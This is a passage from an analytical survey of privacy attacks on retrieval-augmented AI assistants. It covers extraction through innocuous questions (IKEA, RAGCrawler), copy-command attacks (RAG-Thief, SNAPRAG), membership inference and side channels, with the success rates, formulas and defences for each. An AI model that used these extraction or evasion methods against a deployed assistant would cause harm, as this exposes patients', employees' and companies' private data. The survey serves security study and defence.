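The summarizer shows the trade-off between leakage and faithfulness best, because it withholds the full text from the generator. With Gemma-3-27B, adding it cut leakage on the financial texts from 39.2% to 8.5%, but faithfulness fell from 89.6 to 78.5. On the scientific abstracts, leakage dropped from 20.2% to 0.9%, but faithfulness fell from 86.4 to 41.4, a serious loss for a system that has to get scientific claims right.

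Part of the overall correlation probably comes from the summarizer lowering both scores. Without the summarizer, some models were faithful and still leaked little. On the abstracts, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 91.0 for faithfulness with 3.1% leakage, and Kimi-K2 scored 75.2 with 0.3%. An answer can be entirely faithful to a document without reproducing half its words, but it still discloses content from the document, which can be harmful in itself.

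### Disclosure through ordinary questions

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), a formal analysis of threats to these systems, gives the example of a medical assistant. A user asks about common side effects of radiation therapy, and the answer includes details that identify particular patients. The user did not tell the assistant to copy anything and may not have wanted the details.

Measures of copying miss most harm of this kind. If the heat-pump company's assistant states a colleague's salary in one line, it reproduces perhaps ten tokens of an 800-token chunk. Under LeakDojo's measure this is not a leak, even though the support worker has learned the salary.

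*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference, describes IKEA, an attack that collects knowledge in bulk by asking ordinary questions. The attacker starts from the subject of the index, which is usually public, and has a language model list varied concepts within it. He then asks a general question about one concept. If the system declines, or the answer has little to do with the question, he becomes less likely to pick similar concepts later. If the answer is informative, he looks for a new concept that is close to that answer but as far as possible from the last question. He stops following a thread when its questions or answers begin to repeat.

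An example in the first version of Wang, Qu and colleagues' paper (2025) shows how normal the exchange looks. The index held patients' questions to doctors, and the developer's instructions told the generator to answer only from the retrieved material. A question about the causes and symptoms of pelvic discomfort brought back ten causes, one listed twice, and thirteen symptoms, apparently gathered from several patients' records. Any patient might have asked the same question, and the assistant followed its instructions in answering it.

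The collected answers are useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues gave them to a language model as reference material and asked it multiple-choice questions about the original data. It got 92% of the Pokémon questions right, compared with 17% when it had only the little material obtained by attacks that the defences had blocked. When asked to diagnose illnesses from lists of symptoms, a substitute system built from the answers IKEA collected was right 38% of the time, compared with 41% for the original system.

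Some of what IKEA collects would have been available without the index. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to a model with no index, and its answers were already fairly close in meaning to the documents, scoring 0.58 to 0.64 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. The system with the index scored 0.66 to 0.79. The difference in shared wording was larger, at 0.11 to 0.15 without the index and 0.27 to 0.30 with it. The attacker receives the model's own knowledge mixed with knowledge from the index. In the published version of their paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing attacks often fail to separate the two, which their sentence-by-sentence comparison is meant to do.

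### Why IKEA scores 91% in one study and 1 to 31% in another

Wang and colleagues report that IKEA extracted over 91% of text chunks with a 96% success rate. In LeakDojo, IKEA's leakage ranged from 1.0% to 30.6%, but the two studies count different things.

Wang and colleagues define extraction efficiency as

EE = |⋃ {R(qᵢ) : answer i is not a refusal}| / (k × N)

where R(qᵢ) is the set of chunks retrieved for query i. A chunk counts as extracted once the retriever has returned it and the generator has given some answer, whether or not the answer uses it. The measure is therefore closer to LeakDojo's retrieval rate than to its leakage. The pair of figures, 91% and 96%, comes from one combination of generator and embedding model on the health data, with no defence. Other combinations and datasets went as low as 38%.

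The 91% is not a share of the index either. If each of the 256 queries passed four chunks to the generator, as in the team's test of the collected knowledge, an efficiency of 91% comes to about 930 of the roughly 112,000 records in the health data, or 0.8%.

LeakDojo counts a chunk as leaked only if the answer reproduces more than half of it, and IKEA is designed to avoid such copying. In Wang and colleagues' tests of IKEA, the word overlap between answers and documents was mostly 0.2 to 0.3. To compare IKEA with attacks that copy, Zhang and colleagues added a copying command taken from examples in IKEA's published code. The command turned IKEA's harmless-looking questions into obvious extraction attempts, and compliance ranged from 3.8% to 71.8%.

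IKEA's extraction efficiency, 38 to 91%, is best compared with its retrieval rate in LeakDojo, 13.5 to 67.5%. The ranges overlap, and the remaining gap probably comes from the indexes, LeakDojo's stricter similarity threshold and the added command, which shifts the query's embedding. IKEA averaged 24.5 in the KDD benchmark, which uses nearly the same scale. An operator can therefore read 91% as IKEA's best result for avoiding repeated chunks. LeakDojo's 1 to 31% measures copying, which IKEA doesn't normally try to do.

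### Intent detectors and output filters

An intent detector screens queries before the search, like the query block in the KDD benchmark. In LeakDojo, a small language model sorted queries into safe, unsafe and unknown. The system removed the command from unsafe queries and answered what was left. An output filter compares the answer with the retrieved chunks and blocks it if they overlap too much.

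The detector sharply reduced leakage from known commands. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the financial texts with DeepSeek-V3, where the six attacks leaked between 7.3% and 57.5% without a defence. The detector alone cut five of them to below 1% and RAG-Thief to 2.0%. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the instructions, leakage was between 11% and 60% with the detector alone, and between 3% and 30% with the output filter added.

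Prompt Guard, a small model trained to detect prompt injection, held leakage to 2.4% or less for five of the six original attacks and to 12.4% for Pirates of the RAG. Llama Guard, which screens for harmful content, made almost no difference, and leakage was still 56.8% for the attack with generated questions. A request to repeat a document contains nothing harmful, so a content screen is unlikely to block it.

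The output filter can miss copied text in a long answer. Zhang and colleagues measure leakage by recall, the share of a chunk that appears in the answer, because a long answer may contain a whole chunk along with much else. Their filter instead uses the F1 score, which also depends on how much of the answer comes from the chunk and so falls as the answer gets longer. A filter meant to stop copying would do better to use recall.

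Ordinary questions pass both checks. The LeakDojo detector cut IKEA's leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%, but it was reacting to the added command. Wang and colleagues tested IKEA as designed, against intent detection, keyword filtering and a defensive instruction together. Three rival attacks extracted nothing. IKEA's extraction efficiency on the health data was 88%, compared with 87% with no defence and 85% with an output filter. In the 2025 version, the detector's instructions warned that an attacker might ask for information indirectly, but the questions still passed. A stricter detector, like a strict similarity threshold, would start to turn away honest users, so a defender has to look for patterns across many queries instead.

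Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defences in that version were relatively simple. For the 2026 paper they tried a more aggressive one, replacing some of the retrieved chunks with unrelated documents. On the Pokémon data, replacing a tenth of the chunks cut IKEA's extraction efficiency from 61% to 13%, but also cut the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to zero.

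## Finding out whether one document is in the index

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a document, or knows enough about it to ask specific questions, tries to find out whether it is in an index. Bodea and colleagues list this separately from data extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs text they have never seen.

Whether a document is in the index can itself be sensitive information. Suppose an employer has a copy of a doctor's letter referring a job applicant to an addiction clinic, but doesn't know whether the applicant became a patient. If he finds that the clinic's assistant has the letter in its index, he learns that the applicant did. Or suppose a trader gets an unsigned merger contract that may be a forgery. If she can query the law firm's assistant and finds the contract in its index, the deal is probably real. The technique also has legitimate uses.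 Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) point out in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* that an owner could use it in court to show that a company had indexed their documents without permission.

The attacker first has to make the retriever return the document if it is in the index. This is easy because a query that quotes or summarises a document has an embedding very close to the document's own. The attacker then has to tell from the answer whether the generator received the document. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, answers about a document in the index tend to be more accurate, more predictable in their wording and closer to the document in meaning.

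### Asking outright

Anderson and colleagues published what they believe was the first attack of this kind. They quoted a text to the assistant and asked, yes or no, whether it appeared in the retrieved material. One index held 8,000 medical questions and the other held 8,000 Enron emails, and they kept 2,000 similar texts out of each for comparison. When a quoted text was in the index, the system retrieved it more than 95% of the time.

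The generators were less reliable. On the medical data, Llama 3 8B answered yes for 95% of the texts in the index, but also for 20% of those outside it. Flan-UL2, an older Google model, answered yes for all the indexed texts and for 61% of the others.

As a defence, the team told the generator to refuse questions about what its context contained. Llama's yes answers for indexed medical texts fell from 95% to 9%. Flan's fell only from 100% to 67%, while its wrong yes answers fell from 61% to 2%. For Flan, the defence arguably helped the attacker, because the remaining yes answers were more reliable even though a third of the correct ones were lost.

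### Why false positives matter most

A true-positive rate of 95% sounds close to proof, but its value depends on how many candidates are really in the index. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 referral letters, and the clinic's index holds 100 of them. With Llama's rates, the attack flags 95 of those 100 letters and 1,980 of the other 9,900. Fewer than one flag in twenty is right. In general,

P(in the index | flagged) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

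where π is the share of candidates in the index, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. An attack that found only 60 of the 100 letters, but with a false-positive rate of 1%, would raise 99 false alarms, and 38% of its flags would be right. It finds fewer letters, but each flag is about eight times as likely to be correct.

An attacker with one document and a strong suspicion is in a better position. If the trader thinks the contract is as likely genuine as not, a positive result from the 95% attack makes her 83% sure, and one from the 60% attack makes her 98% sure. In both cases, a positive result is better evidence when it comes from the attack with fewer false positives, so researchers report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, usually 1% or less.

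### Thirty questions for under two cents

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, replaced the direct question with an indirect test, the Interrogation Attack. A language model summarises the document and writes 30 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without it. The attacker sends each question with the summary in front, to steer retrieval. Another model, which has the document, supplies the correct answers. The score is

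S = (1/n) Σ (1 if answer i is correct − λ if answer i is "I don't know")

where n is the number of questions and λ is a penalty the attacker chooses. With λ = 0.5, an assistant that gets 24 of 30 right and declines three scores 0.75. One that gets 12 right and declines 14 scores 0.17. A refusal costs more than a wrong answer because a generator that has the document rarely needs to decline.

Naseh and colleagues tested the Interrogation Attack on three public collections of scientific and medical texts, with four small open models as generators. They report about twice the true-positive rate of earlier attacks at 1% false positives. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the attack found 62% of the indexed documents, against 37% for the best earlier method, which asks the assistant to fill in masked words. With Phi-4 on the nutrition collection, the Interrogation Attack found 90% against 27%,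 but with Llama 3.1 on the COVID-19 papers the older attack did better, 48% to 29%.

The model calls cost $0.017 per document at January 2025 prices, not counting the 30 queries to the target. Testing the insurer's 10,000 letters would therefore take $170 in model calls and 300,000 queries. The insurer could easily afford this, but an operator would notice that many queries.

### Fewer questions, or harder ones

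Two attacks published in May 2026 improve on this in different ways. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEntA, which asks open questions instead of yes-or-no ones, so that each answer contains several facts. A small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then checks each sentence of the answer against the document. MEntA needs five questions and costs 15 to 65 times less per document than the Interrogation Attack. When the team removed retrieval but kept the questions and the summary, MEntA did no better than guessing, so its signal comes from the index.

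The study also shows that a popular summary measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), can mislead. AUC is the chance that a random indexed document scores higher than a random absent one. When reduced to five questions, the Interrogation Attack had an AUC of 0.915 on computer science papers with Phi-4, yet it found none of the indexed documents at a 1% false positive rate. Five yes-or-no questions allow few different scores, so too many absent documents probably also got the top score.

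*E-MIA* (Guan, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses harder questions, turning the document into a 28-question exam on its numbers, names and definitions. The questions are multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and a program marks the answers against a key. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, half the usual limit, the exam identified between 82% and 99.8% of the indexed documents, depending on the generator and the collection.

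The table applies each attack's average result to the insurer's letters.

| Attack | Questions per document | True positives | False positives | Letters rightly flagged | Letters wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack | 30 | 62% | 1% | 62 | 99 | 39% |
| MEntA | 5 | 54% | 1% | 54 | 99 | 35% |
| E-MIA | 28 | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 50 | 66% |

These rates come from favourable conditions. All three studies used the same three collections and generators of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and none tested a commercial service. Each team used about 1,000 absent documents, so a 0.5% false-positive rate means about five were wrongly identified as present. An attacker also has to set a cut-off score using documents known to be absent. If those documents differ from the real targets, the actual error rate will differ too.

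### When the index holds a near-duplicate

Naseh et al. and Guan et al. also removed duplicates before testing. Real indexes are full of duplicates, such as successive drafts of a contract, letters written from one template, or a news story on several sites. An assistant can correctly answer questions about a contract's third draft when only the fourth is in the index. Naseh et al. found this effect among their false positives even after removing duplicates. Once an absent document was similar enough to one in the index, its score rose with the similarity.

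Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) tested the problem directly in *Ward*, though for whole sets of documents. They had four language models each write an article from the same invented facts, then tested whether attacks could detect if an index held a given owner's 200 articles. Simple attacks did fairly well when no two articles shared their facts, but none was reliable when the index held other articles on the same facts. In a test with a defensive instruction, one attack, which uses a single question that only the document should answer, classified every absent set as present.

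Their own method got every case right in the main tests. The owner rewrites the documents before publication with a model that favours certain words, and the resulting statistical pattern carries over into the assistant's answers. A publisher can do this, but the method doesn't help someone with a single leaked letter that wasn't rewritten before it got out.

The largest measured effect concerns training data instead of an index. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned models on news articles and set the test to make 1% false positives when the training data held nothing similar. For absent articles with a near-duplicate in the training data, the test answered "present" 99.7% of the time. The real false-positive rate is

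(1 − p)·FPR₀ + p·FPR₁

where p is the share of absent documents that have a near-duplicate, FPR₀ is the error rate without one and FPR₁ the rate with one. This holds for any test, including one on an index. If a tenth of the insurer's absent letters had a near-duplicate in the index, and it fooled the attack half the time, the rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. The Interrogation Attack would then flag about 584 letters wrongly, and only a tenth of its flags would be right.

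How much this protects the owner depends on what the owner wants to keep secret. A trader who wrongly concludes that draft three is in the index, when the firm holds draft four, has still learned about the merger. A publisher in court, however, needs to prove that the company indexed this exact text.

### Hiding the document from a suspicious query

Screening queries for signs of attack does little to stop the Interrogation Attack. A GPT-4o classifier flagged about 1% of its queries, compared with 63 to 100% of the queries from earlier attacks.

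Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, look at the similarity scores instead. A question written to test for one document is unusually close to that document and to nothing else. Their detector, Mirabel, takes the query's similarity to every document in the index, sets the highest aside, and works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rest. It flags the query if the highest score exceeds

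τ = μ + σ·(√(2 ln n) + c/√(2 ln n))

where n is the number of documents and c is about 2.97 if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. For 1,000 documents, τ is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the limit is 0.66.

Mirabel then hides the best match and lets the generator answer from the remaining documents. Choi and colleagues warn that refusing suspicious queries can show an attacker what triggers the filter. Refusing would be even worse with this detector, which fires mainly when the document is present, because a refusal would reveal that the document is in the index. In a test with equal numbers of present and absent documents, hiding the match cut the Interrogation Attack's accuracy from 85% to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

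Studies disagree on how much Mirabel harms honest users. Choi and colleagues found that correct answers to general-knowledge questions over Wikipedia fell only from 27% to 25% in one set and from 73% to 70% in another. With a differentially private system, which adds noise to mask any single document's influence, they fell to 3% and 26%. Choi and colleagues argue that ordinary questions draw on several documents, so losing one does little harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mirabel on collections whose questions concern particular documents, and it flagged between 52% and 88% of the harmless questions. Mirabel would still answer those questions, but without the best-matching document, so a support worker asking about one valve might not get the only chunk that mentions it.

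### When the system refuses correctly

All of these attacks need the generator to receive the document. If a permission check removes it first, the answers are the same as if the document weren't in the index, however many questions the attacker asks. The system can still reveal that the document exists through its refusals, result counts or response times. The studies above did not measure these leaks, but they follow from how such checks work.

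The simplest case is a refusal that reveals a document exists. Suppose the heat-pump company is secretly negotiating to buy a rival, and a support worker asks the assistant for the merger contract. The reply "You don't have permission to view this document" confirms the deal. "I found nothing on that" doesn't, provided the assistant gives the same reply when there is no such contract. The HTTP standard similarly lets a server reply "not found" instead of "forbidden" to hide that a page exists. Giving the generator forbidden chunks and instructing it not to discuss them is riskier than withholding them, because it may specifically decline to talk about the merger.

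The number of results leaks information when the system filters after ranking, meaning it picks the top ten chunks and then drops the forbidden ones. If four of the ten nearest chunks come from the contract, the support worker gets six sources, while a question about a merger she has made up brings back ten. The shortfall shows that something she may not read matched her question. A total such as "14 results" above a list of ten reveals the same thing if the system counts before it checks permissions. Filtering before ranking avoids both leaks, since she then gets the ten best chunks among those she may read. A similarity threshold makes a shortfall harder to interpret, because the number of results then also depends on how many chunks pass the threshold.

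Response times are harder to exploit than refusal messages. A system that finds a forbidden document, looks up its access list and discards it may take slightly longer than one that finds nothing. Suppose the difference is 20 milliseconds and response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. To make the difference three times its standard error, the support worker would need about 1,800 timings of each kind of question, or 3,600 queries to learn whether one document is in the index. A modest query limit prevents that, but it doesn't help if a single refusal message reveals whether the document is there.

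## Copying an index with many queries

An attacker who wants to copy an index usually doesn't know what it holds, and each query retrieves only a few chunks. The measure of his progress is coverage, the share of the index that his queries have retrieved at least once:

coverage = |R(q₁) ∪ R(q₂) ∪ … ∪ R(q_B)| / N

R(q) is the set of chunks that the retriever returns for query q, B is the number of queries, and N is the number of chunks in the index. Each chunk counts once, even if several queries return it. The retrieval score that Qi and colleagues use divides by the number of chunks returned rather than by N, so it can be high even when coverage is very low. If each query returns ten chunks, a score of 25 after 200 queries means 500 different chunks out of 2,000 returned. That would be 50% of a 1,000-chunk index but only 0.4% of their medical collection.

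### How coverage grows

An attacker would copy the most chunks by never retrieving the same one twice. Coverage would then be kB/N. At ten chunks a query, copying 70% of the heat-pump company's 1,000 chunks would take 70 queries, and copying all of them would take 100.

Random draws make a more useful comparison. Suppose each query returned ten chunks picked at random from the 1,000. Any particular chunk would have a chance of k/N, or 1%, of being among them, and a 99% chance of staying out. After B queries it would still be unseen with probability 0.99^B. The same holds for every chunk, so the expected coverage is

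1 − (1 − k/N)^B

The 70 queries that could have covered 70% of the chunks now cover 51%, and covering 70% takes about 120 queries. The last chunks take the most queries to collect. Reaching 90% takes 230 queries, and the attacker needs nearly 690 before the expected number of missing chunks falls below one.

For an index of a million chunks, copying 70% takes 70,000 queries if their results never overlap and about 120,400 if the results are random. When k is small compared with N, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−kB/N), so coverage depends only on kB/N, the average number of times the queries return each chunk. Random draws reach 70% when that average is about 1.2. An index a thousand times larger therefore needs a thousand times as many queries, and doubling k halves the number of queries.

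### Why real queries do worse than random draws

Real queries don't sample an index evenly. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together, so different questions about thermal cut-outs return mostly the same ten chunks. Some chunks, such as a manual's introduction that touches on every subject in it, come back for all sorts of questions. Others are hard to retrieve. If the index holds forty warranty letters written from one template, a question about warranties returns ten of them, and some of the rest may appear only when a question names the right customer.

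The formula can allow for this. If chunk i has a chance pᵢ of appearing in the results of any one query, the expected coverage is

1 − (1/N) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^B

If some chunks are more likely to be retrieved than others, an attacker can expect to copy less of the index from the same number of returned chunks. Suppose half of the 1,000 chunks take nine of the ten places in each set of results, and the other half share the tenth. Each query then has a 1.8% chance of returning a given popular chunk and a 0.2% chance of returning a given unpopular one. Reaching 70% coverage takes 263 queries, compared with 120 if all chunks were equally likely, and reaching 90% takes 804 instead of 230. The early queries collect mostly popular chunks, and progress slows sharply once few of those are left. Chunks that none of the attacker's questions would retrieve stay uncopied, however many more queries of the same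 kind the attacker sends.

An attacker can reduce this problem by using the answers he already has to choose his next query. The published attacks differ mainly in their method for choosing it.

### Databases behind search forms

Developers of web crawlers faced the same problem two decades earlier. Many databases sit behind a search form, so a crawler can't follow links to their pages and has to guess search terms. *Downloading Textual Hidden Web Content Through Keyword Queries* (Ntoulas, Zerfos and Cho, 2005) treats the choice of keywords as a covering problem, where the goal is to reach as many documents as possible with the fewest resources. Its adaptive policy uses the documents already downloaded to estimate which keyword would return the most new ones. In one test, a policy from the paper downloaded over 90% of a site with 14 million documents in fewer than 100 queries.

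That is more than 126,000 new documents per query, which is possible only if the site lists a very large number of matches for each search. Other search forms show only the first k matches. For these, *Optimal Algorithms for Crawling a Hidden Database in the Web* (Sheng, Zhang, Tao and Jin, 2012) gives algorithms that extract every record with a number of queries within a constant factor of the minimum. The crawler needs exact search conditions and a notice from the form when there are more matches than it shows. If a search for flats under £500,000 has too many matches to show, the crawler splits the price range in two and searches each half.

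A retrieval system based on embeddings offers neither of these. An attacker can't split a question about valves into two narrower questions that together return every chunk about valves, and the system returns ten chunks whether ten or ten thousand are relevant. He also sees a written answer instead of a list of records, so he has to guess which chunks the answer came from.

### Choosing the next query from what has come back

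One approach is to base new queries on text already extracted. *RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used a small language model to write ten continuations of each extracted chunk, five backwards and five forwards, and used these to guide the next queries. Because neighbouring chunks often overlap, a chunk's first and last lines also help to retrieve its neighbours.

They tested RAG-Thief on three indexes of 100 chunks each. Each query retrieved three chunks and included a command to copy them. In 200 queries, the attack recovered 69 to 79% of the chunks from the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel, but only 51 to 60% from emails and medical dialogues, where one record is little help in predicting the next. Those queries returned up to 600 chunks, six times the size of the index. 600 random draws would have covered 99.8% of the index, while RAG-Thief's recovery was levelling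 off. They also built test assistants on OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze platform, using the novel and the medical dialogues, and the attack recovered 71 to 89% of the chunks from these.

Continuing a text works poorly when the documents have nothing to do with each other. Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, in *Pirates of the RAG*, presented at the ECAI conference in 2025, steer by keywords instead. The attacker keeps a list of them, each with a relevance score that starts at 1 for the first keyword. A small language model writes a query from three keywords, which a program draws at random in favour of high scores. Each new chunk supplies new keywords, and these start at the highest score then on the list. When a query brings back a chunk the attacker already has, the keywords lose points according to how close they are to it:

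new score = max(0, old score − γ)

The penalty γ lies between 0 and 1. If "valve" starts at 1 and loses 0.4 each time a query returns duplicates, it drops out after three such queries. The attack ends when every score is zero, so the attacker can decide when to stop without knowing how large the index is.

On three indexes of 1,000 chunks, 300 attempts covered 33 to 56% of the chunks. When the attack ran until it stopped by itself, it covered 90 to 96%, but this took 4,305 to 9,805 attempts. An attempt can take several queries because the attacker tries a small set of copying commands until one works. On the Wikipedia index, 33 times as many attempts brought in only 2.6 times as many chunks. Time was hardly an obstacle, though, because writing a query took 11 to 15 seconds on average with models small enough for a home computer. That adds up to about 35 hours for the slowest full run.

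*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate the index's mix of subjects and spread its queries over them. It clusters the keywords from the extracted text and uses each cluster's share of the keywords to estimate how common its subject is. The next query starts from a heavily weighted subject and adds others that lie as far as possible from those already chosen. The attacker then scores several draft questions by the weight of their subjects and by how little they share with earlier questions, and sends the best. A decay rule applied between queries is meant to favour neglected subjects, but as printed it multiplies every subject's weight by the same factor. This can't change their order, so the variety probably comes from the other steps.

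With 250 queries on medical dialogues, ALDEN extracted 594 to 688 different chunks, depending on the generator. Pirates of the RAG extracted 419 to 475 and RAG-Thief 220 to 378. Queries guided by the true mix of subjects did only slightly better than ALDEN's own, so its estimate of that mix seems good enough. These counts can't be converted into coverage of the index, because it is unclear what was counted. The retriever returned three chunks per query, or 750 in all, yet Lyu and colleagues count up to 1,714 leaked chunks including repeats, so they must be counting something other than whole retrieved chunks, perhaps separate fragments of an answer.

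### Planning for the whole index

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models the attacker's aim as an adaptive stochastic coverage problem. The attacker has B queries, each of which uncovers some of the chunks in the index. He can't be sure beforehand which chunks a query will uncover, but he sees each result before choosing the next query. He tries to uncover as many different chunks as possible, on average.

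They prove that the problem is adaptively monotone, meaning that another query never lowers coverage, and adaptively submodular, meaning that the expected gain from a given query never grows as the attacker collects more chunks. For example, a query that returns ten chunks about valves adds ten new chunks if the attacker asks it first, but only three if he already has the other seven.

In a problem with both properties, the attacker can use a greedy rule that sends, at each step, the query with the largest expected number of new chunks. On average, this rule collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy would collect with the same number of queries.

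The argument is easiest to follow without the randomness. Suppose the best plan of B queries would retrieve 900 different chunks. Whatever the greedy attacker has so far, running all B of those queries would bring his total to at least 900. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/B of the gap between his current total and 900, and his own next query does at least as well. After B queries, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap remains. That fraction is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, so he has at least 569 chunks.

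### What the guarantee assumes

The greedy rule needs the expected gain of every possible query. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker can't calculate this, because they see answers instead of chunks and can't search through every possible query.

Their proof also assumes that the system handles each query independently and with fresh randomness, for example in its rewriter, so earlier results don't affect what an unsent query is likely to return. This assumption fails for a chat assistant that takes earlier messages into account and for an agent that writes its next search from passages it has just read.

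A deeper problem is that earlier results do change what an attacker should expect if he doesn't know the index. If an answer about a pump mentions a product recall, the expected gain from asking about recalls goes up, which adaptive submodularity rules out. In effect, the theorem describes a planner who already knows what the index contains and is unsure only how the system will process each query. It is a reasonable benchmark for planning, but it doesn't guarantee that the actual attack, RAGCrawler, will collect any minimum amount.

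### How RAGCrawler estimates the gain

Like IKEA, RAGCrawler sends ordinary questions that contain no command to copy text. A language model on the attacker's side turns each answer into triplets, such as "pump P3 – uses – valve V7", rereads the answer for facts it missed, and adds the triplets to a graph, merging entries that mean the same thing. The attacker can't see how many new chunks it has retrieved, so it uses the growth of the graph as a proxy.

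To choose a subject for the next question, the program gives each entity in the graph a score. One part of it is

g + c·√(log M / (n + 1))

where g is the average growth of the graph after questions about this entity, n is the number of those questions, M is the number of times the program has picked any entity, and c is a constant. The second term favours entities that the attacker has rarely tried. With c = 0.5, the value that worked best, and M = 100, an entity he has never asked about gets a bonus of 1.07, while one he has asked about 20 times gets 0.23.

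The other part of the score is based on gaps in the graph. If most pumps have a listed replacement part and P3 has none, the index probably holds a chunk that names one, so the program may ask for it. The program discards questions that are too similar to earlier ones, and after a refusal it is less likely to return to the same subject.

Yao and colleagues tested this on random samples of 1,000 documents from four public collections: papers on COVID-19 (TREC-COVID), scientific papers (SciDocs), nutrition texts (NFCorpus) and medical dialogues. They used four generators, and the retriever returned ten documents per query. Within 1,000 queries, RAGCrawler covered 66.8% on average (ranging from 46.5 to 84.4%), IKEA 46.1% and RAG-Thief 9.6%.

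That is the best of the three, but random draws would have covered more than 99.9% with the same 1,000 queries. The table compares the number of queries RAGCrawler needed when Llama 3.1 8B was the generator to the two calculated values.

| Coverage | No overlap | Random draws | Nutrition texts | Medical dialogues | Scientific papers | COVID-19 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 69 | 200 | 209 | 457 | 1,107 |
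| 70% | 70 | 120 | 595 | 568 | 1,163 | 4,040 |
| 90% | 90 | 230 | 1,753 | 2,434 | 3,330 | not reached in 5,000 |

To reach 70% coverage, RAGCrawler needed about 5 to 34 times as many queries as random draws. The ratio was higher at 70% than at 50% on all four collections, as happens when some chunks are much harder to reach than others. IKEA's coverage of the scientific papers nearly leveled off, rising only from 51% after 1,000 queries to 56% after 5,000. RAGCrawler reached 94% on the same papers, so planning across the whole graph evidently helps with the chunks that are hard to reach.

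The attacker needs few resources. His model calls cost $0.33 to $0.53 for each run of 1,000 queries, and a small open model did about as well as the commercial one. He also doesn't need to know the subject in advance. When he had to infer it from a single opening question, average coverage fell only from 69% to 65%, although he misidentified the subject of the COVID-19 papers as "Medical Research on Impact Factors".

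### What the operator's settings change

A larger k, the number of chunks returned per query, lets an attacker copy more of the index with the same number of queries. On the COVID-19 papers, 1,000 queries covered about 28% with k = 5 and more than 60% with k = 20. Coverage only roughly doubled when k quadrupled because more of the chunks were repeats. Lowering k slows the attack but worsens answers to questions that need many passages.

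The embedding model also affects coverage, but less predictably. When Yao and colleagues replaced BGE with GTE, coverage of the COVID-19 papers rose from 49% to 77%, while coverage of the medical dialogues fell from 81% to 73%.

Rewriting each question to clarify it and remove any hostile intent made extraction more effective. RAGCrawler's average coverage rose from 69 to 74%, because its questions have no hostile wording to remove and clearer questions retrieve more relevant documents. RAG-Thief's coverage rose from 15 to 58%, because the rewriter removed the copying command that had been causing refusals. Splitting each question into several variants and merging the results left RAGCrawler's coverage almost unchanged, at 69.5%.

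The jump in RAG-Thief's figure shows how much coverage can depend on refusals, because Yao and colleagues count retrieved documents only when the system answers. This may also explain why *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) reports very different coverage for the same attack, which it ran on 1,000 COVID-19 papers with the same generator and a BGE embedding model. RAG-Thief's coverage was 13% in Yao and colleagues' test and 86% in *SNAPRAG*, while RAGCrawler's was 49% and 73%. Differences in the sample, in k or in the copying command could all contribute, so a single coverage figure for either attack is a poor guide to how well a particular system will resist it.

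### Chunks retrieved and text recovered

Coverage counts the chunks that reached the generator, but an attacker may recover much less. Coşğun and colleagues measured the difference on five indexes of 1,000 documents. They counted a document as recovered if the attacker's copy had a word-overlap score above 0.5 with the original. They tested RAGCrawler and their own attack, SNAPRAG, which adds a copying command. SNAPRAG writes its queries without a language model, by changing words in chunks it already has until their embeddings move away from the text it has covered.

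| Index | RAGCrawler: retrieved | RAGCrawler: recovered | SNAPRAG: retrieved | SNAPRAG: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | 49.0% | 0.1% | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia | 63.9% | 1.0% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| Neural Bridge dataset | 38.4% | 0.4% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| COVID-19 papers | 73.4% | 0.2% | 92.6% | 92.1% |
| Scientific papers | 84.1% | 0.5% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

Each attack sent 1,000 queries. SNAPRAG recovered nearly everything it retrieved, while RAGCrawler recovered at most 1%. RAGCrawler's low recovery is expected because it asks ordinary questions, and the generator combines several documents into a short answer. RAGCrawler's 84% is therefore no threat to a publisher worried about verbatim copies, but it is a threat to a company whose manuals hold facts that a rival could use in almost any wording.

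Yao and colleagues tried to measure the facts in two ways. One is a fidelity score, which finds the collected answer most similar to each document in the index and averages the similarities. RAGCrawler scored 0.605, IKEA 0.559 and RAG-Thief 0.417. These differences are small given how much the three differed in coverage. On the COVID-19 papers with the Llama generator, IKEA retrieved 16% of the documents and scored 0.495, while RAGCrawler retrieved 49% and scored 0.591. The score doesn't measure the share of the content the attacker has, because an answer about one COVID-19 paper resembles many other COVID-19 papers, and documents he never retrieved still add to the average.

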